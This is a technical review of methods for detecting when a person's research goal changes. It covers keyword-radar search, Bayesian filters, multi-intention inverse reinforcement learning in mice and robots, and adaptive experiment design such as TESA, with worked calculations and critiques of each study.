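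Suppose the user has rated only "gesture recognition", at 1, and that "hidden Markov models" has a similarity to it of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we scale all keywords to the same length and use the researchers' settings, the weight is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. The predicted relevance and the bonus are both 0.53, for a score of 1.07. A keyword with a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.27.

For each of the ten keywords in the inner circle, the system also recalculates all the scores as if the user had just rated that keyword 1. It places the keywords that would become relevant in an outer ring, so the user can see where each choice would lead before she makes it. This should help someone whose goal is still forming. Finally, the system retrieves 20 articles that match the new estimate, chosen to include some variety, and waits for the next correction.

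The same arithmetic shows what happens after a goal shift. Suppose the user loses interest in recognition algorithms and gives a rating of 1 to "virtual reality", which shares no articles with "gesture recognition" in this example. A keyword with a similarity of 0.8 to either one now scores 1.07. The formula gives old ratings as much weight as new ones, which is a mild form of the stationarity assumption, so the estimate blends the abandoned goal with the current one. If she also drags "gesture recognition" off the radar, the keywords near it fall to 0.53 while those near "virtual reality" stay at 1.07. The system can therefore follow her shift if she indicates both what she no longer wants and what she wants now.

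It is worse at anticipating a jump to an unrelated subject. A keyword that shares no articles with anything she has rated has a weight of zero, so its predicted relevance and its bonus are both zero. The bonus therefore encourages exploration only around topics she has already reacted to, and she has to type a new query to reach anything further away.

### Whether showing the estimate helped

Ruotsalo and colleagues tested the system with 30 graduate students, who had half an hour to gather articles and write short answers for an essay on robotics or semantic search. Ten used the radar, ten used a simpler version that listed the ten most relevant keywords, and ten could only type queries. Experts who did not know which system each student had used graded the answers from 0 to 5. They also judged which displayed articles were relevant and which of those were novel, meaning uncommon.

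| | Radar | Keyword list | Typed queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade for answers | 2.79 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Share of all novel articles displayed | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Actions per session | 38.9 | 21.2 | 8.7 |
| Typed queries per session | 7.8 | 7.1 | 8.7 |

Both interactive versions led people to many more novel articles, and people used the keywords in addition to typing. But only the radar group wrote better answers, so estimating intent and retrieving better articles was apparently not enough. The researchers credit the richer visualisation, but the radar also offered up to 200 keywords for possible future interests, while the list showed only keywords for current interests. The experiment can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the extra suggestions.

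The difference in grades is also less certain than the reported significance level (p = 0.007 against the list) implies. The test statistic is far too large for two groups of ten people, so the researchers must have counted each graded answer separately. Each student gave several answers, and a good student probably did well on all of them.

The study did not observe goal shifts. Two postdoctoral researchers had set the questions in advance, and the experts judged whether articles suited the assigned topic, not whether they matched what the student wanted at that moment. When a student dragged a keyword, she might have been correcting a wrong estimate or pursuing a new interest, and the researchers did not ask which. They had also excluded anyone who already knew the topic well, so the results may not apply to expert users.

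### Phases of data analysis

Researchers in visual analytics, the study of how people reason with interactive charts and maps, try to infer intentions without asking for corrections. They use the term *analytic provenance* for the history of how an analyst reached a finding, including her actions and the reasoning behind them. Software can log the actions, but someone has to infer the reasoning.

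*Dynamic Prefetching of Data Tiles for Interactive Visualization* (Battle, Chang and Stonebraker, 2016) describes ForeCache, a system that infers an analyst's current goal to help predict which part of a large map she will look at next, so that it can load that part in advance. The paper divides map browsing into three phases. In foraging, which is close to exploring, the analyst scans at a coarse scale for interesting patterns and forms hypotheses. In sensemaking, which is close to confirming, she compares neighbouring areas in detail to see whether they support a hypothesis. In navigation, she moves between the two scales.

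The researchers asked 18 scientists to search satellite data for areas with a lot of snow, and labelled the phase of each move by hand. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into categories, to predict the phase from the analyst's position on the map, the zoom level, and whether she had just panned, zoomed in or zoomed out. It identified the phase correctly 82% of the time.

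Unlike the search experiment, this study followed changes within a single person's session. But the researchers described the phases partly by zoom level, which was also one of the classifier's inputs, so some of the accuracy comes from recovering their own definition. The classifier might label zooming in to admire an odd coastline as sensemaking. As with the geoscientists on the simulated dune, the scientists could change phase without changing goal, because they had one fixed assignment, to find snow. These limits hardly matter for ForeCache, where a wrong guess causes only some unnecessary loading.

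### What scientists ask AI assistants for

Records of people using AI assistants cover far more people than these experiments, and the users choose their own questions. The Asta dataset contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions from February to August 2025, all from users who agreed to share them. Haddad and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to label 30,000 of the queries with one or more of 16 intents. These ranged from finding a particular paper to interpreting the user's own results, such as explaining why one bacterial strain provoked a stronger immune response than another.

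This analysis shows in detail what researchers ask for, but it does not show goals changing within a task. The question-answering tool did not accept follow-up questions at the time. The paper finder did, but to make the tools comparable, Haddad and colleagues analysed only the first query of each conversation and left follow-ups for later work. They also compared people's early and late queries as they gained experience with Asta, but those queries may span many unrelated tasks. The team removed all user identifiers from the public version of the data to protect privacy, so other researchers will find it hard to reconstruct individual paths.

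*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own users, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

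智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of the study, reports that scientists asked ChatGPT to propose questions in about 23% of messages about research ideas. In 36% they asked it to improve an idea they already had, and in 35% they asked for help with a specific problem. The remaining 6% fitted none of these categories.

The pattern makes the type of request a promising signal, since scientists appear to hand over more of the choice when they have not yet committed to a question. However, these are proportions of messages, so they do not show that the same scientist first asked for proposals and then for an evaluation. Some people may usually ask for ideas while others bring their own. Even a scientist who did switch might still be exploring, because refining a question comes before testing a hypothesis.

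Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, with the highest rate, 38%, for writing and communication. This is not a rate of goal shifts, because a scientist who asks for clarification may not have understood the output, and one who asks for a check may suspect an error. A request for a revision could mean that the output did not meet the original request or that the scientist now wants something different.

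Other results from the study suggest that much of this follow-up was repair. The most common difficulty, named by 45.4% of surveyed participants, was the time needed to check and correct outputs. Within the same kind of scientific task, scientists also followed up more often when the request called for more expertise, probably because such requests lead to more mistakes or need more judgement.

Follow-up messages also don't always show that a user's goal has changed. Suppose a scientist asks for an analysis of grain size, sees the result, and decides that moisture is more interesting. If her next message asks about moisture without mentioning the earlier answer, a classifier could reasonably count it as a new request. The analysis she abandoned would then appear to have satisfied her.

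Other AI companies have published even larger collections. *AI for scientific discovery* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude models, and *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) uses about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Both examine which scientific tasks people bring to AI. This helps an assistant estimate how common each kind of request is before it has evidence about a particular user. To detect a shift in goals, the assistant also needs data on how often one kind of request follows another within the same piece of work.

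### Nobody recorded the true goal

An algorithm that detects goal shifts needs examples in which someone knows what the goal was and when it changed. Logs seldom contain this, so researchers add labels afterwards. The ForeCache team labelled moves by hand, and Haddad and colleagues used a language model. OpenAI used automated classifiers, and its researchers saw the results without reading the messages. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check a label against the message.

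Even a good classifier can produce many false goal shifts. Suppose a classifier labels each message as exploring or confirming and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will label two neighbouring messages with the same true goal differently 18% of the time, because it will get exactly one of them wrong. A conversation of ten messages has nine such pairs, so it will appear to contain 1.6 shifts on average even if the scientist's goal never changed. Assuming that goals usually persist from one message to the next would remove many of these false shifts but could miss brief real ones.

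Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. When two experts in the SciNet study judged the same articles and keywords, their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but they were judging whether a document suited a known topic, which is presumably easier than guessing from a few clicks what someone wanted.

Researchers can instead ask people to think aloud as they work. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* and found that voicing thoughts had almost no effect on performance, though it tended to slow people down. Asking people to explain their actions did change their performance, usually for the better. A researcher who interrupts a geologist to ask why she turned back may therefore prompt her to think harder about her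 goal, and perhaps to settle on one. Even without interruptions, people can voice only the thoughts they notice, and they may not yet have words for a goal that is still forming.

Asking people about their goals afterwards doesn't interrupt their work, but they then have to reconstruct their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A scientist looking back on a project has the further difficulty of knowing how it turned out. If the dip in the wet sand became her main finding, she may remember looking for it well before she actually was.

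## Algorithms that detect a change of goal from behaviour

A program working alongside a scientist can record her actions, but it has to infer her goal from them. The simplest way to detect a change of goal is with a Bayesian filter, which estimates how likely each goal is and updates the estimate after every action. A filter with two goals, exploring and confirming, is small enough to work through by hand, and many of the more elaborate algorithms extend the same idea.

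### A filter with two goals

Let b be the probability an observer assigns to the geologist on the dune confirming rather than exploring. Suppose b starts at 0.10, and the probability s that she switches goals is 0.10 in either direction. Suppose also that she takes a repeat measurement 20% of the time when exploring and 70% of the time when confirming.

After each action, the filter first allows for the chance that she has switched goals since the last one:

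p = b(1 − s) + (1 − b)s

It then applies Bayes' rule. If the action was a repeat measurement, the new belief is

b = 0.7p / (0.7p + 0.2(1 − p))

When b is 0.10, p is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The first term is the chance that she was already confirming and still is, and the second is the chance that she has just started. The first repeat raises b to 0.126/0.290, or 0.43. A second repeat raises it to 0.74 and a third to 0.89. A sample on new ground lowers b, because she has an 80% chance of taking one when she is exploring and a 30% chance when she is confirming.

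In the White Sands simulations, a repeat has to mean returning to a location the geoscientist had already left. Most of the geoscientists planned three to five measurements at every location, so a filter that counted each of these as a repeat would detect a goal shift at the first stop.

Allowing for a switch matters most after a long survey. Under the stationarity assumption (s = 0), an observer who started with even odds and saw ten samples on new ground would need to see eight returns before confirming looked more likely than exploring. With s = 0.10, two returns in a row are enough, because the chance that she has just switched keeps b from falling below about 0.06.

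### Fast detection and false alarms

With a higher switch probability, the observer detects goal shifts sooner but also raises more false alarms. The table below assumes that the observer raises an alarm when b passes 0.5, and that the geologist has surveyed long enough for b to fall to its minimum. The last column gives the chance of at least one alarm during her next ten samples if she is still exploring and returns to old ground 20% of the time for ordinary reasons.

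| Switch probability | Returns in a row needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 89% |

At 0.30, every return sets off an alarm. This setting also keeps b below about 0.87, however many times she returns, because she might have just switched back. The best setting depends on how often people really change goals and how much a false alarm matters. It matters little if the program only reorders a list of suggestions, but a lot if it sends a robot back up the dune.

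*GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in robots that people steer remotely. If the software treats the goal as constant, its estimate can get "stuck" on the first target. If it reacts too readily, the robot's help swings back and forth between two targets. To avoid both problems, a neural network uses the last three seconds of motion to estimate whether the operator has just changed targets. As evidence of a change builds up, the system discounts old evidence faster and gives more weight to new motion.

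On test data, the network detected 96.9% of changes of destination and 99.11% of changes of target object within half a second. These rates do not measure false alarms. In recordings of a real robot arm, the new system settled on the correct target earlier than its predecessor in 13 of 20 episodes.

Contreras and colleagues needed training examples in which they knew exactly when the goal had changed, so they generated them in simulation. A language model chose each new target from a list and gave a reason. They did not count a new way of approaching the same object as a change, which trained the network to ignore changes of method. But a robot arm veering towards another object reveals a change of goal within a fraction of a second, whereas a geologist might take only a few samples an hour.

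A program analysing a finished record can estimate goals more accurately than one working live, because it can also use later actions. After the geologist's first return in the example above, the filter gives a probability of 0.43 that she is confirming. After two more returns, the same model gives a probability of 0.78 that she was already confirming at the first return.

### Learning the goals and the switches together

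The filter above used made-up probabilities for each action. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate them from data, but the problem becomes circular when goals switch. Estimating the reward function for confirming requires knowing which actions the person took while confirming, but identifying those actions requires the reward function.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) solves this by alternating between the two. The method assumes that there are a fixed number of goals, each with its own reward function, and that the person's goal follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of each possible next goal depends only on the current one. A table with an entry for every pair of goals replaces the filter's single switch probability.

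The algorithm, called expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the switch probabilities and the reward functions. It uses the whole record to calculate how likely each goal is to have motivated each action, re-estimates the probabilities and functions from those results, and repeats both steps.

Zhu and colleagues applied the algorithm to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 positions and one source of water. For mice that had been short of water, it recovered one reward function that led them to the water and another that led them back to the entrance. The researchers named these modes "thirsty" and "tired". The mice usually started in the thirsty mode and seldom returned to it after switching to the tired mode. For mice with free access to water, the two modes were "exploring" and "tired".

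An earlier method, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, instead lets the reward change smoothly over time. The new algorithm predicted the mice's moves better, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals probably change in steps. But in a simulated test, the new algorithm beat the smooth one even when both had only one fixed goal to work with, so some of its advantage comes from how it estimates each reward function rather than from switching between them.

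It is also unclear whether scientists change goals in discrete steps. The White Sands studies suggest that scientists balance coverage against testing, and that balance can shift gradually.

Another of the experiments shows how easily a change of strategy can look like a change of goal. Nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked, and the working spout changed whenever a mouse had learned which one it was. The algorithm found three modes:

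- In "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not. They chose correctly 86% of the time.
- In "disengaged", they mostly stayed after a success but chose at random after an error.
- In "exploration", they switched sides every time, whatever had just happened.

The mice presumably wanted water throughout. The algorithm distinguished three ways of trying to get it, which the researchers interpreted as three intentions.

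### The explanation with the fewest switches

If the reward can change at every step, an algorithm can explain any behaviour in countless ways. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even one move is ambiguous, because someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. They propose choosing the explanation with the fewest changes of reward.

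One algorithm starts at the end of the recorded behaviour and works backwards, extending a stretch for as long as one fixed reward function could explain all of it. When no single function can, it marks a switch and starts a new stretch. Its designers prove that this method always finds the minimum number of switches.

They tested it on a simulated agent that moved around a five-by-five grid for 50 steps and changed its reward function five times. When the algorithm knew the agent's exact probability of taking each action, it found all five switches. When it had to estimate those probabilities from example runs, it needed a huge number of them:

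| Runs observed | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The algorithm never found more switches than there were, so with too little data it misses real goal shifts rather than reporting false ones. But it requires the goal to change at the same moments in every run, and observing a geologist in the field can't provide eight million walks over the same dune with the same turning point.

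The preference for fewer switches also helps when there is less data. In the two-goal filter with s at 0.10, each additional switch multiplies an explanation's probability by 0.1/0.9, so an explanation with one more switch has to fit her actions more than nine times as well to be more probable.

Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the reward is always a mixture of a few components whose weights change over time. This assumption would suit a scientist who moves gradually from coverage to testing. In simulation, the method recovered two components, one rewarding being at home and the other being at the water.

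### PRISM and goals that depend on history

In a Markov chain, the probability of switching goals depends only on the current goal, so the chain can't represent someone who becomes more likely to switch after several disappointments. For example, a geologist might ignore one odd reading but turn back after the third.

In May 2026, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* introduced PRISM, which replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network. The network reads the record one step at a time, keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, and outputs a probability for each goal. Training repeats three steps:

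1. For every action, multiply the network's probability for each goal by the probability of the action under that goal's reward function. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the network so that its outputs move closer to these results. An optional penalty discourages rapid switching.
3. Re-estimate each reward function from all the actions, weighted by the results of step 1.

If the network gives confirming a probability of 0.3 and the geologist then returns to the wet sand, step 1 gives 0.21/(0.21 + 0.14), or 0.60, using the filter's probabilities for a return. The calculation is the same as in the filter, except that the network's output replaces p.

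One of the three kinds of data used to test PRISM came from a simulated agent that tried to cross a grid. The test was designed to require memory, and each barrier the agent hit added 15 percentage points to its chance of giving up and going home, up to a maximum of 90%. PRISM's memory helped only a little. It predicted the agent's moves in new runs slightly better than the Markov-chain method of Zhu and colleagues. It also recovered the reward for giving up with less error (5.60 against 6.12), though the margins of error overlap. A method with one fixed reward had a larger error than both on giving up (6.74), but a smaller error than PRISM on the agent's main goal (2.06 against 2.40).

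In the mouse maze, PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, a 2025 method that also takes history into account. If these are averages per move, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52% and SWIRL gave it 48%. Guessing among the four possible moves would give 25%. PRISM's three goals corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring.

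The third dataset contained recordings of people operating a robot arm. PRISM divided the recordings into four phases that the researchers could easily name: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. The probability that PRISM typically assigned to the next action rose from 8% with one goal to 31% with four.

These percentages probably overstate how well PRISM could predict what someone will do next. In the mouse maze, for example, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the goal it assigns can depend on that action. The scores therefore measure how well the model explains behaviour, which is easier than forecasting it.

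The scores also do not show how many goals there were, because they kept improving on both the mouse and the robot data as the number of goals rose to six, the most that the researchers tried. The researchers chose three and four, partly because larger numbers split behaviour into fragments that were hard to name. Zhu and colleagues had chosen two goals for water-deprived mice from the same experiment.

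*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that doesn't need the number of goals to be fixed in advance. It builds on a method that always leaves some probability for a new goal. If nine of a person's actions so far belong to one goal and three to another, a typical setting gives the next action a 1 in 13 chance of belonging to a new one, before the algorithm takes the action itself into account. In the basic model, though, each goal is a place to reach, so it could represent "get to the wet end of the slope" but not "find out whether wet sand weakens".

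PRISM also analyses only finished records. A version that could run live fitted the data about as well, but its reward functions were harder to interpret.

### Which earlier actions still matter

Some of a person's earlier work usually remains useful after their goal shifts. The geologist's survey readings from the wet sand, for example, also help her test the dip. An algorithm that discards everything before the shift loses this information, but keeping everything may cause it to go on inferring the old goal.

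*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a robot that helps someone cook. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and a bank of action sequences that would produce each one. It tracks up to three candidate sequences of the cook's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. When the cook takes a new action, the robot adds it to every candidate. The robot infers a change of goal if no candidate still fits a recipe, and otherwise assumes that the goal is the same.

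The robot then drops earlier actions that few recipes use and keeps more general ones, such as fetching fruit, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe.

It also chooses actions that make the cook's goal easier to identify. It does jobs that many recipes share and leaves the more distinctive ones to the cook.

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot on all 870 pairs of a first and a second recipe, using simulated cooks who changed recipe at most once. In one condition, the cooks made a mistake 10% of the time. When they made no mistakes, sessions averaged 28.7 steps. Compared with a Bayesian filter much like the one above, the new method identified the second recipe sooner after a switch, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps.

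The comparison does not show how much the candidate sequences contributed, because the robot also steered the cook and used a separately trained classifier to guess the recipe. In a separate test, that classifier identified the recipe 86.8% of the time.

In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie, then put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method quickly recognised that the goal had changed to a fruit parfait, while the filter recognised this only at the final step.

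This method detects a switch only if people do something that their old goal rules out. Putting yogurt in a glass rules out making a smoothie, but very few of the samples a geologist might take would rule out a survey. A geologist who returned to the wet sand ten times could still be making a careful map.

### When behaviour changes for another reason

An algorithm whose model allows only the goal to change will tend to classify any lasting change in behaviour as a new goal. The geologist's three returns to the wet sand could have at least four causes: a new goal, a new belief about her instrument, something she has learned about the dune, or fatigue. If all four are equally likely beforehand and make a return equally likely, the filter's 0.89 is their combined probability, and each has a probability of only about 0.22. More returns would raise the combined probability but would not help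 distinguish between the causes.

To tell them apart, an observer needs a situation in which they predict different actions:

| Explanation | What she would probably do next |
|---|---|
| She wants to test whether wet sand weakens | Sample wet sand elsewhere |
| She still wants a map but distrusts the instrument | Repeat odd readings in dry sand too, and stop once they agree |
| She still wants a map but has learned that strength changes over short distances | Sample closely wherever readings change quickly |
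| She still wants a map but is tired | Choose nearby locations and take fewer measurements |

Even these predictions overlap, and she could be both tired and curious about the dip.

Economists can test whether any fixed set of preferences could explain a person's choices. The test is based on Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. Suppose that on Monday, a sample on new ground takes the geologist two hours and a repeat takes one, and she spends eight hours on four new samples. On Tuesday the times are reversed, and she spends eight hours on four repeats. On each day, she could have collected the other day's samples in four hours and used the remaining four to collect more. If more samples are always better, no fixed preference between new samples and repeats explains her choices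 on both days.

A surveyor who samples different locations on Monday and Tuesday may still have the same goal on both days, because Monday's samples change what she needs on Tuesday. This is a general difficulty with inferring goals from research. A location becomes less useful once she has sampled it, so her preferences about where to go next change even if her goal doesn't. An algorithm that assigns a constant reward to each location could easily mistake that change for a new goal.

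To avoid the mistake, the algorithm would have to track everything she has measured. On a dune with 22 locations and up to three measurements at each, there are about 18 trillion combinations, compared with 127 positions in the mouse maze. Researchers can shrink this number by using a summary such as the information level, but they must then assume that the summary captures what she cares about.

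### People who are still learning

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) measured how much less accurately an observer infers an agent's goals when it ignores the agent's learning. They simulated agents learning to move around a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that wrongly assumed the agent followed a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Assuming that an experienced agent was still learning was about as harmful.

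Observers who knew that the agent was learning did much better, even when they were wrong about how it learned. In one typical case, they gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across most of the learning rules tested.

People's behaviour while they are learning can also reveal preferences that their later behaviour does not. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions, each of which is equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Once she knows this, she has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. But while she is still learning, she will tend to repeat an action that gave her the fruit she wanted and avoid one that didn't. An observer who sees both the outcomes and her reactions can work out her preference.

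Something similar may be true of scientists. A geologist's reaction to a surprising reading, for example, could reveal more about her goal than a long series of samples she planned in advance. However, Giles and Chan studied only simulated agents with simple learning rules and did not test whether people learn the same way.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* groups runs that an agent made at about the same time. If the agent learns slowly, its behaviour barely changes within a group, so the algorithm can treat each group as coming from one fixed policy and infer the reward from how the policies differ between groups. The algorithm requires the agent's learning rule and learning rate, which are available for software agents but not for scientists.

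### What research tasks rarely provide

The main algorithms in this area depend on things that are hard to obtain when one scientist is working on one problem:

| Method | Possible goals | Data used for learning or inference | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (water-deprived mice) | Two, chosen by the researchers | 200 runs through a maze | Four |
| PRISM (mice) | Three, chosen by the researchers | 238 stretches of 500 moves | Four |
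| Shehab and colleagues | Not fixed in advance | Up to eight million runs | Five |
| Ghose and colleagues | 30 listed recipes | 300,000 sample action sequences | A fixed set of cooking steps |
| Contreras and colleagues | Places and objects that the robot can identify | 175,000 simulated movements | Continuous motion |

Field studies like those at White Sands offer far less data, sometimes only a few decisions per scientist. Pooling data from many scientists would help only if they had similar goals and expressed them in similar ways.

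A research team needs less data if it specifies the goals in advance. For example, it could use the information and discrepancy rewards to calculate how likely each action is when a scientist is exploring or confirming. It would then have to estimate little more than the switch probability and how consistently scientists follow each reward. The team would also have to be able to list the possible actions, which is feasible when they are sampling locations but much harder when a user can write any sentence to an AI assistant.

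The hardest requirement to meet is a complete list of goals, because open-ended research often produces goals that nobody could have listed beforehand. A filter with only two goals will always choose between those two, even if neither fits.

A partial remedy is to add a third option, "something else", that makes only vague predictions. Suppose the geologist has a 5% chance of walking to a different dune if she is exploring or if she is confirming, and a one-in-three chance if she is doing "something else". If the probability of "something else" starts at 5% and we ignore switching, one such walk raises it to 26% and a second to 70%. The program still could not identify her goal, but it could stop making suggestions based on the wrong one and ask her.

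## Choosing the next experiment while the scientist's goal is changing

Once a program has detected a goal shift, either from the scientist's behaviour alone or because the scientist announced it, it still has to choose what to measure next. The standard methods need a fixed target. Active learning usually aims to make one model more accurate. *Bayesian optimisation* searches for the highest value of a score. It fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far, then picks a measurement that is likely to score well or to reduce the model's uncertainty.

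Suppose the geologist first asks a robot to find the strongest sand on the dune. The robot samples efficiently for that question, taking 18 of its first 20 readings near the peak and two in the wet sand. She then asks instead how much weaker the wet sand is than the sand near the peak. If single readings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two places has a standard error of √(1/18 + 1/2), or 0.75. Ten readings in each place would have given 0.45. A robot that keeps the old target will probably take its next reading near the peak, which leaves the standard error at 0.74. A reading in the wet sand would lower it to 0.62.

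A more general target can reduce this problem. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, argue that maximising one quantity does not suit research that aims to understand a whole system. After consulting staff and users at an X-ray facility, they designed a score that is high where measurements change quickly:

U(xᵢ) = Σⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) · exp(−h(xᵢ, xⱼ)² / 2h_min²)

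Here g is the difference between two measurements, h is the distance between their locations, and h_min is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest sample gets a weight of 0.61, and one twice as far away gets 0.14. The program recalculates the scores as data arrive. In 300 simulated X-ray experiments on a mixture of four phases, the program reconstructed the mixture with about a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid.

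This score would have suited the geoscientist on Mount Hood, who cared about the boundaries between patches. But it is still based on one fixed idea of what is useful, so it would not suit someone who wanted a precise value for the middle of a patch. It can also count noise as real change.

### TESA: letting the scientist mark what is interesting

*AI-Assisted Scientific Data Collection with Iterative Human Feedback* (Mandel, Boyd et al., 2021) describes a method in which the scientist can revise the target as results come in. In one example, a psychologist varies the number of stimuli from 1 to 20 and finds that reaction time rises as expected, except at 10, where it is very low. She now wants more data at 10, a goal she could not have specified in advance.

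Their program, the Threshold Estimating Sampling Algorithm (TESA), works as follows:

1. It samples all points evenly at first. At regular intervals, it shows the scientist the estimated curve with margins of error.
2. The scientist marks the points that look interesting, called keypoints. She can also unmark earlier ones.
3. The program estimates how many samples she needs to judge a point, based on roughly how many each keypoint had when she marked it.
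4. It takes most new samples (90% in the tests) at the keypoint with the fewest so far. Otherwise it samples the point with the fewest overall, unless that point already has as many as she seems to need.

In step 3, the algorithm assumes that the number of samples needed at a point is equally likely to be anything up to an unknown maximum. If she has marked k points, and the largest sample count at the time of marking was m, the estimated chance that the maximum exceeds a larger number n is (m/n)^(k+1) with the settings from the tests. For example, if she has marked two points and m is 14, the chance that the maximum exceeds 28 is (14/28)³, or one in eight. The algorithm draws a new threshold from this distribution before every sample, so once every unmarked point has 28 samples, only about 1.25% of new samples go to unmarked points.

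Mandel and colleagues judge a program by this score:

score = k / Σ C(nᵢ) − (number of samples taken elsewhere)

C(n) = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n + ε))

In this formula, k is the number of true keypoints, the sum runs over those points, and C(n) is the margin of error after n samples. The researchers set δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.02, so the margin is 0.39 after ten samples and 0.19 after 40. With two true keypoints, the first term is 2.6 after ten samples at each and 5.2 after 40 at each. Every sample taken elsewhere subtracts one point. Even 300 samples at a single keypoint would raise the first term only to 14, so the score depends mostly on how many samples are taken away from the true keypoints.

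### What the zero-regret result guarantees

An ideal program that knew the true keypoints would always sample whichever one has the fewest samples so far. *Regret* is how much more the score would have risen at a given step if the ideal program had chosen the sample. Mandel and colleagues prove that TESA's expected regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. To achieve this, a program must sample every true keypoint without limit while the share of samples it takes elsewhere shrinks to zero. A program that always reserves a fixed share of its samples for unmarked points cannot achieve this.

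The proof assumes a fixed set of truly interesting points. The scientist may mark the wrong points at first, but once a point has enough samples, she marks it if and only if it belongs to the set. The researchers left it to future work to bound how quickly the regret falls, so we can infer little from the result about an experiment with only 50 samples.

They also ran simulations with real data on avocado prices and sales, mood disorders among technology workers of different ages, and reaction times to squares of different sizes. Simulated users marked points by simple rules, such as choosing peaks and troughs. In 500 runs of 10,000 steps for each combination of data and rule they tested, TESA accumulated less regret than even sampling, two general-purpose algorithms and an earlier method called UWPS. With UWPS, the scientist predicts the whole curve in advance, and the program samples where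 the results differ most from her prediction.

In the human experiment, 101 online workers played the role of scientists. The analysis included only the 21 who answered all the quiz questions about the task correctly. They marked an average of 1.9 points in the first round and 3.4 in the last. Twenty of them said TESA had done better than UWPS at sampling interesting places when they were shown the data both had collected. The average scores were −113 for TESA and −243 for UWPS.

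The design of this comparison favoured TESA because TESA, unlike UWPS, had used the participants' latest keypoints. Participants saw these keypoints on both graphs, with a count of how many samples each method had taken away from them. The result supports collecting feedback during an experiment, but it does not show how much TESA's threshold adds beyond sampling the marked points more often.

If the scientist's interests change, the fixed set no longer exists and the guarantee does not apply. TESA would still react quickly to a new mark, because a newly marked point with few samples immediately gets most of the new samples, but it would be slower to help her find new points. Suppose she has marked ten points under the old goal and the largest count is still 14. The estimated chance that she needs more than 28 samples is now one in 2,048. If her new goal depends on a subtle effect that takes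 50 samples to see, TESA will almost never collect that many at an unmarked point. She could mark points just to request more data, but she would have to know which ones.

### Voting on spectra to build a target

In *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system*, Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a system for scientists who recognise an interesting result when they see it but cannot define one beforehand. They used an atomic force microscope to study thin films of a ferroelectric, a material whose electric polarisation can be reversed by a voltage. At each location, the microscope recorded a spectrum, a curve showing how the material responded to a changing voltage.

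The operator rates each spectrum 0 (bad), 1 (good) or 2 (very good). The first one she likes becomes the target. For each later spectrum that she likes, she also chooses a number p from 0 to 1 for how strongly it should influence the target. The new target is a weighted average:

T_new = ((1 − p)·V·T_old + p·v·S) / ((1 − p)·V + p·v)

Here S is the new spectrum, v is its rating, and V is the total of all earlier ratings. Bayesian optimisation then searches for locations whose spectra resemble the target, predicting these locations from small patches of an initial image. During voting, a location also receives a bonus if its spectrum is rated highly.

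The value of p determines how easily the operator can change her mind. Suppose her earlier ratings add up to 10 and she then rates a very different spectrum 2. With p at 0.5, the new spectrum makes up 17% of the new target. With p at 0.9, it makes up 64%, and with p at 1, it replaces the old target completely. Even after a complete replacement, the old ratings still count towards V, so if she rates the next spectrum 2 with p at 0.5, it will make up only 14% of the target, although the target before it came from a single spectrum.

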